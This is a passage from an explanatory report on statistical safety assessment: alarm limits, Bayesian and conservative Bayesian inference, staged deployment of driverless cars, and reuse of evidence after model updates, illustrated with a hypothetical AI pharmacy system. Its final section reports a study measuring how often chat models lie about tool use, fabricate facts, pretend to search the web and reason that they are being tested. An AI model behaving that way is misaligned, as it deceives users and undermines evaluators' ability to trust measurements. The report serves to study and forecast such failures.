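An alarm shows that the count would be unlikely if the safety case were right, but it doesn't show the cause. Under EPRI's guide, plants should consider what caused each failure, whether the failures share a cause, and whether staff completed earlier corrections and found that they worked. They should also look for similar failures elsewhere in the industry. A plant that decides the equipment does not need closer monitoring has to record its reasons. EPRI advises plants that are in doubt to draw up an improvement plan instead of trying to justify not having one.

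The review may also find that the limit was wrong, perhaps because the equipment now runs more often. EPRI allows plants to change a limit after they exceed it, but warns them to document the reasons carefully, since the change can look like an attempt to escape closer monitoring. The pharmacy chain could reduce this suspicion by having someone other than the system's manager approve the change and by also reporting the result under the old limit.

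If a month has 31 wrong drafts, the chain should first check whether a new grader, duplicate entries or a rise in requests explains the count. Its reviewers should then look for a shared cause, such as a software update, and count the gross errors. If the errors are dangerous or still accumulating, the chain should immediately add a second check on every draft, without waiting for statistical confirmation.

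To decide whether the rate has really risen, the chain needs data from after the alarm. The month that set off the alarm is a biased sample, since the chain singled it out for its high count. If the true rate is still 20, months that reach the limit of 29 have about 31 wrong drafts on average, so a false alarm will typically look like a rise of about 50%. The next month's count doesn't have this bias. If it also reaches 29, chance is a poor explanation, because at a true rate of 20 both months would reach the limit in only about one pair in 850.

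If the rise is real and the chain can't reverse it, the number in the safety case is wrong. The chain then has to revise its estimate of harm and decide whether the system is still acceptable.

### Do limits tolerate failures?

An alarm set at four wrong doses a month seems to mean that three patients can receive the wrong dose each month without anyone having to act. Critics can fairly ask why a safety system should allow for any harm to people.

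The chain must still respond to each wrong dose by contacting the patient and finding the cause; the limit only determines when it questions its risk estimate. Nuclear practice makes the same distinction. EPRI's guide calls for a documented decision about closer monitoring after any functional failure, even if the equipment is still within its limits. Setting the limit at one wrong dose would not make patients safer, because the alarm would go off in 63% of months with the system performing exactly as predicted, and staff would soon treat it as routine.

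If one wrong dose a month is too many, the mistake was to accept that rate in the safety case before the system went into service. The chain would have to improve the system or add another check, then derive a lower alarm limit from the new prediction.

The objection does reveal a weakness in limits based on predictions. A chain that predicted two wrong doses a month instead of one could set its alarm at six instead of four, with the same false-alarm rate. Pessimistic predictions therefore make alarms less likely, so a developer might prefer them. Reviewers have to judge the predicted rate against a safety target before they accept any limit based on it. The calculation leaves no such allowance for failures that, according to the safety case, should almost never happen. Under EPRI's scheme, the first failure in a period sets off the alarm if the model predicts 0.05 or fewer.

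## Updating the risk estimate with operational data

When an alarm turns out to be genuine, the pharmacy chain knows that a number in its safety case is wrong, but not what to replace it with. Bayes' rule combines the old estimate with the latest counts. Both are useful because the old estimate may rest on good evidence, and a few months of counts can mislead on their own. The rule starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of the unknown rate was before the new data, and produces a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards.

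### Adding new counts to old ones

For each possible value of the rate,

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that value were the true one.

For a failure rate λ, analysts usually choose a gamma distribution as the prior. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. If x failures then occur in exposure T, the Poisson likelihood is proportional to λ^x e^(−λT), and the product is proportional to

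λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with the x new failures added to a and the new exposure T added to b. The prior therefore has the same weight as an earlier record of a failures in exposure b.

The usual prior for a probability of failure on demand is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β). After r failures in n demands, the posterior is Beta(α + r, β + n − r), so the prior has the same effect as observing α failures and β successes.

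Analysts with no earlier evidence often use the Jeffreys prior. For a failure probability, this prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is equivalent to observing half a failure in one demand. For a failure rate, it is equivalent to observing half a failure in zero exposure. The prior gives consistent answers whether analysts work with the failure rate or the average time between failures.

If the prior is right, a 95% posterior interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. The classical intervals used so far show only how surprising the data would be if the rate were outside them.

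### The pharmacists' miss rate

Suppose the chain's prior for m, the probability that a pharmacist misses a wrong draft, is Beta(1, 19). This prior has a mean of 5% and the same weight as observing one miss in 20 wrong drafts. Over six months and 6 million requests, pharmacists correct 108 wrong drafts. The chain then compares every approved draft with its prescription and finds 12 more that they missed. With 12 misses in 120 wrong drafts, the posterior is Beta(13, 127), which has a mean of 9.3%. The estimated harm rate rises from 1 to about 1.9 serious harms per 10 million requests.

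The 95% interval for m runs from 5.1% to 14.6%, so the miss rate is almost certainly above the 5% in the safety case. To find an interval for the harm rate, the chain also needs the other two numbers in its risk model. Suppose a trial before launch produced 20 wrong drafts in 1 million requests. For h, the share of missed errors that cause serious harm, the chain's prior has the same weight as observing one serious harm in 10 missed errors. The chain then traces 10 of the 12 patients and finds that one suffered serious harm.

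| Quantity | Prior counts as | New data | Posterior mean | Harms per 10 million requests if only this quantity is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, wrong drafts | 20 in 1 million requests | 120 in 6 million | 2 per 100,000 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| m, misses | 1 in 20 wrong drafts | 12 in 120 | 9.3% | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| h, serious harm | 1 in 10 missed errors | 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.2 to 4.8 |

With all three uncertain, the interval runs from about 0.2 to a little over 5. The increase in the estimate comes entirely from m, but most of the interval's width comes from h, because the chain has little data on it. The harm rate has about a 70% probability of exceeding the chain's target of 1 per 10 million.

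More data on wrong drafts would barely narrow the interval. Waiting for more harms would be slow and would mean more patients getting hurt, so the chain might ask doctors to judge how dangerous each wrong dose missed by the pharmacists could have been. To meet its target again without improving the pharmacists' check, the chain would need a system that drafts at most 1.1 wrong doses per 100,000 requests, about half the present rate.

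### How much weight a prior deserves

Beta(1, 19) is a weak prior, so the new data largely determine the updated estimate. With the same 12 misses, stronger priors that also have a 5% mean give very different results.

| Prior for the miss rate | Counts as | Posterior mean | Harms per 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | Half a miss in 1 | 10.3% | 2.1 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 1 miss in 20 | 9.3% | 1.9 |
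| Beta(10, 190) | 10 misses in 200 | 6.9% | 1.4 |
| Beta(100, 1,900) | 100 misses in 2,000 | 5.3% | 1.1 |

A developer could hide poor operational results by claiming to have been very sure of the risk beforehand, so reviewers should ask what evidence supports the weight given to the prior. For example, a Beta(10, 190) prior might be reasonable if pharmacists had actually missed 10 of 200 realistic seeded errors.

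The formula also averages old and new evidence whether or not they are compatible. If the true miss rate were 5%, pharmacists would miss 12 or more of 120 wrong drafts less than 2% of the time. That is a reason to ask whether something has changed since the chain gathered its earlier evidence. If so, the old and new misses shouldn't be added together.

### Why few failures make priors dangerous

With 12 failures in 120 demands, reasonable weak priors give similar answers, but with no failures they can differ greatly. If a system has no failures over exposure T, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1.9/T on the failure rate, while a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives 3.0/T. Using the Jeffreys bound instead of 3.0/T would reduce the distance that Kalra and Paddock required driverless cars to travel without a death from 275 million miles to 176 million.

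The gap between results from different priors can be much wider. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a safety device that acts only when called on. An assessor is 75% confident that it fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that 75% confidence. After 10,000 demands without failure, the beta prior used for comparison in the paper gives 99.3% confidence in the claim, while the least favourable consistent prior gives 88%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,200 failure-free demands with the beta prior and about 20,500 with the least favourable one.

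The difference comes from how each prior distributes the remaining 25% of its probability. The beta distribution puts more than half of it on failure probabilities above 1 in 1,000, which a few thousand failure-free demands nearly rule out. The assessor never expressed that opinion, which resulted from choosing a distribution for its convenient mathematics.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids these unintended beliefs. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior least favorable to the safety claim among those that fit these beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to records that contain failures. The method has four steps.

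1. **State the partial beliefs.** The assessor has confidence θ that the true failure probability X is at most ε, the developer's engineering goal. The assessor is also certain that X is no lower than some tiny floor, because even perfect software runs on hardware that can break.
2. **State the claim and the data.** The claim is that X is at most p, a limit less strict than the goal. The data are k failures in n trials.
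3. **Find the worst admissible prior.** This puts all its probability on two values. The share θ goes on the value between the floor and the goal that makes the data least likely. The share 1 − θ goes on the value beyond p that makes the data most likely.
4. **Apply Bayes' rule.** The result is a lower bound on the confidence of anyone who holds the stated beliefs.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) outlines why two values are enough. For any admissible prior, they find three values that give the same posterior confidence: one that meets the goal, one between the goal and the claim, and one beyond the claim. The middle value can only raise confidence in the claim, so they move its probability beyond the claim. They then move the two remaining values to the worst positions the beliefs allow.

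If no failures have occurred, the worst position for the good value is the goal itself, and the worst position for the bad value is right at the limit p. The bound is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

After 10,000 failure-free demands on the safety device, θ(1 − ε)^n is 0.75 × 0.905 = 0.679, and (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n is 0.25 × 0.368 = 0.092. The confidence is 0.679/0.771, or 88%.

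An assessor doesn't have to believe that the failure probability is exactly one of two values, but going above 88% requires another belief and evidence for it. No number of failure-free trials can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the only stated belief about values below that goal is the floor.

Zhao and colleagues warn against finding the worst prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a limit, and then using it to calculate another, such as the expected failure rate. Each quantity has its own worst prior, so the second result always errs on the optimistic side.

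### Road testing with and without deaths

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem of showing, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers. They assume an engineering goal of making the cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and a lower limit on the death rate of one per 10^15 miles. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

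One death changes the comparison completely. The right-hand column below follows from their formula and, for the classical method, from the exact Poisson bound.

| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative, 90% sure of the goal | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Conservative, 10% sure of the goal | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

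The 69 million figure looks surprisingly low for a conservative method. With no deaths, the required distance is approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence. Any assessor who is more than about 49% sure of the goal needs fewer miles than the classical method requires. The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unsaid, but it takes θ at face value. If the evidence justified 70% instead of 90%, the requirement would rise from 69 million miles to 194 million. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, so most of the confidence comes from the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

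After a death, the choice of floor strongly affects the result. The worst prior now assumes that a car that meets the goal is as safe as physically possible, so a death is extremely unlikely unless the car fails to meet it. Changing the floor from one death in 10^15 miles to one in 10^12 would reduce the 1.6 billion miles to about 0.9 billion. Assessors should report results for several floors, because few could say which is right.

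Zhao and colleagues also work out a long-term case with 43 deaths and a limit 20% below the human rate. Demonstrating that the fleet meets this limit takes 6.4 billion miles with a flat prior and 79 billion with the conservative method. At 79 billion miles, the fleet's observed death rate would be about one-sixteenth of the limit. The paper compares these distances with a classical figure of 5 billion miles, but that figure comes from Kalra and Paddock's test of a weaker claim, that a fleet 20% better than human drivers is better at all.

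### When clean tests undermine confidence

The calculations so far assume that each mile or demand is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, failures tend to come in runs, and so do successes. The assessor states how probable such positive correlation is, and the method again searches for the worst prior.

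The table applies their formula to the safety device, for an assessor who is certain of independence and for one who gives positive correlation a 1% probability.

| Demands without failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | More than 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | More than 99.9% | 34% |

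If there is a little doubt that outcomes are independent, confidence rises at first and then falls as the clean record grows. With independent outcomes, a device that only just met its goal of 1 failure in 100,000 demands would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 without a failure. But if successes came in very long runs, even a poor device could produce such a record. As the record grows, this second explanation becomes more likely relative to the first. Salako and Zhao give two practical examples of how this could happen. Every test may have been easy, or the check that should register failures may be broken.

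The paper's own example shows a larger effect. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a prior probability of only 0.35%, that bound rises to 0.1. The paper describes this as a difference of four orders of magnitude, but 0.1 is about 2,100 times 0.000047, which is a little over three orders of magnitude.

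A few failures can help in the long run, because one failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. A perfectly correlated device would fail every time or never. Further failure-free operation can then raise confidence towards certainty, although each failure also greatly increases the number of failure-free tests required. Confidence also need not fall if the assessor has grounds to believe that the device may contain no faults. With 75% confidence that it is fault-free and 1% doubt about independence, overall confidence levels off at 98.7%. Such a belief may be plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system, but it is hardly plausible for a language model.

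These are worst cases, and a sensible assessor would investigate long before confidence fell to 34%. An operator whose AI system has gone a year without a recorded failure should seed known failures and audit a sample of its outputs. If the detector finds the seeded failures and the sample is clean, the pessimistic explanations become much less plausible.

### Confidence bootstrapping

When confidence in a system depends on a record of safe operation, its operator can start with a small deployment and use safe operation at each stage to support the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalised this approach, called confidence bootstrapping, in 2022. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that conservative inference gives a lower bound on the probability of failure-free operation over a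 limited future period, and that this bound rises as safe operation accumulates.

The following example shows how this can work. An assessor is 90% sure that a driving system has no fault that could kill anyone, and knows nothing about how dangerous it is otherwise. If it does have such a fault, let q be the probability of a death per mile. After n miles without a death, the chance that the next s miles also pass without one is

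[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^(n+s)] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^n]

The worst q is intermediate, because a very dangerous system would probably have killed someone already, and a nearly harmless one will probably also get through the next stage without killing anyone. Using the worst q each time gives these limits.

| Length of the next stage | Chance of a death in it, at most |
|---|---|
| First stage, with no earlier operation | 10% |
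| Ten times all earlier operation | 7.3% |
| Equal to all earlier operation | 2.6% |
| One-tenth of all earlier operation | 0.4% |

An operator that never more than doubles its total mileage at any stage therefore keeps the risk of each later stage below 2.6%. The chance of a death over all stages could still be 10%, because staging does not remove the original doubt. But staging makes the operator more likely to discover that a system is dangerous while the fleet is small, when it can stop before the same fault kills many people.

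The argument holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same from stage to stage, since applying evidence from an earlier version to a later one needs further justification. The early miles must be as difficult as the later ones, someone must notice every relevant failure, and the operator must stop when one occurs, even if it has made commitments to investors. The 90% figure also needs its own evidence.

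Critics can object that the public bears the early risk. Passengers in the first cars may have volunteered, but pedestrians have not, and the assurance gained from their exposure mostly benefits people who encounter the cars later. A defender might answer that delay also leads to deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. But the conservative bound cannot show that the first pedestrians are no worse off, because it only limits the chance of a death during a first stage of 1 million miles to 10%, compared with about 1% for human drivers.

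The operator could reduce the early risk with supervising drivers or low speeds, but the early miles would then be less like the later ones and provide weaker evidence about them. The objection is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence before the first stage and to accept slower growth after it. It does not rule out staging, because a full launch on the same evidence would expose more people at once.

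### What happens when records omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad examine how the level of detail in operating records, which they call fidelity, affects a safety claim. They consider a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Their low-fidelity records give the number of failures but not their types.

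Omitting the type of failure from the data makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can make a large difference after one. Suppose the monitor makes one mistake after about 900 billion decisions without failure. If the data omit the type of failure, the conservative method requires roughly 10 billion further decisions without failure to restore 95% confidence in the original claim. If the data include it, the method requires about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

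Recording the type of each failure can lead to a more pessimistic result because a good monitor might almost never make one kind of mistake. Suppose the one observed failure was a false positive. Under the worst-case prior, good monitors almost never produce false positives, so the failure points strongly to a bad monitor. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred cannot draw that inference. If the assessor also has no minimum rate for each type of failure, a good monitor might never produce false positives. A single false positive then reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it.

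The thousandfold gap arises in an extreme case, where the claim is almost as strict as the engineering goal. For a claim 100 times looser than the goal, the paper's formulas give about 1.4 billion further clean decisions without the type and 1.5 billion with it. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and do not connect them to the risk for a whole vehicle. One failure can still reduce confidence in the looser claim to zero, but only under a prior that few assessors would hold.

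If two failures occurred and nobody recorded the types, they propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for two false positives, for two false negatives and for one of each, then report the lowest. Recording the type is better but can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, somebody has to work out whether there would have been one without the braking. The pharmacy chain has an easier task, since its reviewers can compare each wrong dose with the prescription and mark it as gross or subtle.

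### Reassessing each car after deployment

Records can also omit where a failure happened. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, argues that a single accident rate for a fleet can hide individual cars that are unsafe because of where they drive. He proposes to reassess each car continuously instead of once a year or less often. Popov, Salako and Muhammad all work at City St George's, University of London.

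His method divides driving into conditions, such as city streets in rain. The accident probability in each condition has a beta prior, which the manufacturer updates with data from the whole fleet. The share of a car's driving in each condition is estimated from its own mileage. The car's expected accident rate is the average of the accident probabilities, weighted by those shares.

Popov illustrates the method with five imaginary cars that each drive 100 miles across five conditions, because he could not find real accident data with enough detail. Their accident rates are far higher than those of real cars, and his prior implies 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles. If none of the cars has an accident, the expected rate for car 1, which drives only 7 of its miles in the most dangerous condition, falls to 1.9. Car 3 drives 45 miles in that condition, and its expected rate rises to 2.6. That is 36%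 higher than car 1's rate, although the cars are identical. If car 3's estimate used only its own 100 miles, it would be 3.0, because it would leave out the accident-free miles that other cars drove in the same condition.

A manufacturer could use such estimates to warn or withdraw only the cars whose use invalidates the safety claim, instead of recalling the whole fleet. The calculation depends on the cars identifying driving conditions correctly. It also treats the accident probabilities in different conditions as independent, although one software fault could raise several at once. Popov acknowledges that his method would then underestimate the probability of very high accident rates.

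He considers his approach better than conservative inference, which he found was not always the more cautious of the two. Salako and Muhammad reply that conservative inference would have been more cautious if it had also accounted for the driving conditions. The guarantee from conservative inference covers every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only for the data and model that the assessor supplies.

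The pharmacy chain could apply Popov's division to its shops. The earlier rates were 1 wrong dose per 100,000 requests for adults and 11 per 100,000 for children. A shop near a children's hospital, where half the requests are for children, should therefore expect 6 per 100,000, three times the chain's average. The shop would need years to establish this rate from its own errors, but it can measure its share of requests for children in a week and take the two error rates from the whole chain.

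## Carrying evidence across model updates and new uses

The pharmacy chain has spent six months measuring how often its AI system drafts a wrong dose. If the developer then replaces the model, the measured error rate is evidence about the new model only if some argument links the two models, for example that the developer fixed known faults and changed nothing else. The same problem arises if the chain keeps the model but starts using it for hospital prescriptions.

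Many AI models are replaced before they can build up much of a record. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, GPT-5.1's data cover about four weeks before GPT-5.2's begin. In four weeks, the chain would let about one wrong dose reach a patient on average, which is far too few to tell whether the rate has changed.

### How much of the old record to keep

The strictest policy is to discard the old record after any change. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They find this too severe, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The opposite policy is to keep the whole record as if nothing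 had changed.

A compromise is to give the old record a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose the old model had x₀ failures in exposure T₀ and the new one has x failures in exposure T. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated rate is

(0.5 + w × x₀ + x) / (w × T₀ + T)

The old model drafted 120 wrong doses in 6 million requests, or 2 per 100,000. Suppose the new model drafts 16 in its first 500,000 requests.

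| Policy | Counts as | Wrong drafts per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the old record | 16 in 0.5 million | 3.3 | 1.9 to 5.1 |
| Weight it at 10% | 28 in 1.1 million | 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Keep all of it | 136 in 6.5 million | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.5 |

Keeping all the old data gives the narrowest interval, but the old data then outweigh the new. If the new model's true rate is 3.2, the pooled estimate will take six months to move even halfway to that value.

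The right weight depends on how much updates usually change the rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rate estimated from x₀ failures has a variance of about 1/x₀. If σ is the standard deviation of the change that an update makes on that scale, the update adds σ² to the variance. The old record is then worth 1/(1/x₀ + σ²) failures of the new model, which gives

w = 1 / (1 + σ² × x₀)

For 120 old failures, a weight of 10% corresponds to a σ of 0.27, or changes of roughly 30%. With that σ, even an unlimited record of the old model would count as only about 13 failures.

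OpenAI's models have changed more than that. Williams and colleagues publish the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content for four successive models, which gives 27 changes from one model to the next. The median change was a factor of about 1.5, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6 if the changes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chain's 120 old failures would then get a weight of 2% and count as about three. Some of the variation came from chance and from changes in traffic, so 0.6 probably overstates the effect of the model alone. The chain should fix its weight before it sees the new model's results, so that it can't pick the weight that gives the most convenient answer.

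An update can also change numbers that seem unrelated to the model. If the new model's wrong drafts are 20% gross and 80% subtle, rather than an even split, the pharmacists' miss rate rises from 5% to 7.4%, although they still miss 1% of gross errors and 9% of subtle ones. Expected harm per wrong draft falls slightly because subtle errors are less dangerous. Analysts can therefore carry over the separate miss rates for gross and subtle errors into the chain with more confidence than the overall miss rate.

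### Replacing a system with one believed to be no worse

Regulators in several industries accept a change if the new system is at least as safe as the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what follows from believing that a new system is at least as safe as the old one, using conservative Bayesian inference to find the prior least favourable to the new system.

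The assessor has confidence c that the new system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than the old one's. If the old probability is known to be p, the expected failure probability of the new system is at most

1 − c × (1 − p)

If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, and the old one fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, this bound is about 10%, because the remaining doubt allows for a new system that fails every time. A few tests without failure lower the bound sharply. If the assessor has the same confidence in the new system and is 99% confident that the old one fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, the bound falls to about 0.5% after 10 demands without failure and to 0.104% after 1,000.

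More testing never takes the bound below 0.1%, because the assessor has stated no belief that either system is better than that. The bound can go lower if the assessor believes the old system may have no faults. With 50% confidence that it has none, 10,000 demands without a failure lower the bound to 37 failures per million demands.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution as the prior for a new system is optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old device fails on 1 demand in 100, and otherwise it fails on 1 in 100,000. If the assessor uses the same prior for the replacement, 1,000 tests without a failure practically rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure probability of 10 per million. But the improvement may have only reduced the failure rate in the bad case to 1 in 1,000. A device with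 that rate would pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so the tests don't rule it out, and the expected failure probability is 49 per million.

The relative gap between the two estimates grows with testing. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's failure probability averages 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the ordinary update gives 83 failures per million demands and the least favourable prior gives 138. After 100,000, they give 9 and 26.

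### What supports a claim of "no worse"

Salako and colleagues describe six situations in which an assessor might believe that a change has made things no worse, and explain why some doubt remains in each.

| Reason to expect no deterioration | Source of doubt |
|---|---|
| Developers built the new system with better methods | It may be an unusually poor product of a good process |
| Engineers removed known defects | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
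| Engineers added an independent safety monitor | Extra safety equipment occasionally does harm |
| Tests contained more inputs that strain the hardware than real use will | The test software may be faulty, or people may misjudge which inputs are hard |
| Tests contained more inputs that tend to expose design faults | The tendency may not hold for this system |
| The system moves to a milder environment | It may still prove less reliable there |

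Adding a monitor gives the strongest support, because the new system should fail only on some of the demands that the old one failed on. A newly trained language model usually belongs in the first row. Training can remove some of the old model's errors while creating others, so the reason to believe the new model is better is mainly the developer's record with earlier models.

OpenAI's published figures are weak evidence of improvement between models. Of the 27 changes in disallowed-content rates between successive models, 14 were increases. Some of these increases were tiny, and changes in what users asked for may explain others. Still, a reviewer with only these figures would have little reason to be 90% confident that the next model's rate for a given kind of content will be no higher.

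### The same car in a new season

An operator may also want to reuse evidence when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao proposed a framework for this in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026). They illustrated it with a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer. They left changes to the car's software for later work.

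The paper measures exposure in scenarios, such as a stretch of driving in which traffic develops around the car. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability in winter is at most 1 in 10,000, and equally confident of the same limit for summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, but the paper does not derive the 90% from these shares. The method assumes that no failures have occurred in either season.

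Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 clean summer scenarios give 84.4% confidence in the claim, and that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

The two confidence levels are too high for the stated assumptions. The following prior satisfies all of them.

| Probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
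|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 (the car always fails) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

Under this prior, 200 clean summer scenarios give 82.7% confidence, and adding the record of 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to 84.7%. A conservative bound has to hold for every admissible prior, so it cannot be higher than these figures. The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios is more reliable. It would take about 160 more clean summer scenarios to get the same increase, so the 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to at most that many summer ones.

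A longer clean winter record can lower confidence in the summer claim. Under the same prior, 20,000 clean winter scenarios would lower it to 53%, because they strongly favour the last row, in which the car never fails in winter but does worse in summer.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) had already described this effect in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Someone who is 90% confident that a car is no less safe in summer than in winter may be less confident after learning that it is extremely safe in winter, because a better record is harder to match.

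Their remedy is a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. Whatever the old failure probability turns out to be, the new one is no higher with probability φ. Good results from the old setting then no longer reduce confidence in the new one. As the clean old record grows without limit, the conservative confidence approaches the value from the earlier formula for a single system, with φ in place of θ, the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets its goal. Old operation can therefore help only if φ is higher than θ, and its greatest possible worth in clean new demands is about

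ln[φ(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − φ))] / (p − ε)

where ε is the engineering goal and p the claimed limit.

For the car, φ is 90% and θ is 80%, so even an endless winter record would replace only about 900 clean summer scenarios. The assessor would then need about 830 clean summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence, instead of 1,730 without any winter record. That is a useful reduction, but the assessor has to defend the stronger belief, which would be hard if summer brought hazards that winter lacked, such as crowds of cyclists.

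### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A software developer can often test a new model on the inputs its predecessor received. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a forecasting method called deployment simulation.

1. **Sample.** They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. **Replay.** The new model writes the next response. They found no meaningful benefit in simulating further turns.
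3. **Search.** An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Forecast.** They fix the instructions for each grader and use the share of replayed responses it flags as the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders measure the rates in real traffic.

The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, API use, and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 covered harmful content or conversations and most of the rest covered forms of dishonesty.

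The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test, because the researchers registered them publicly before anyone on the team looked at the results. They had improved the method and revised the forecasts after the model's release, so the forecasts were blind but not strictly pre-release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the three models and 20 categories, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 either way.

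| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly, so that forecast was very useful. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model pretends to search the web and which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a decrease, but the behaviour became three times as common.

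The researchers had predicted that their method would beat the old rates overall, but it did not. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the test of its average advantage gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split makes the method look better than it is, because using the old rates means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

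Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response in the test, so it predicted no change. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the method was right in 20 cases and the usual test in 16.

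Replay also gave closer estimates than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not call that result confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

### Replay errors and changes in traffic

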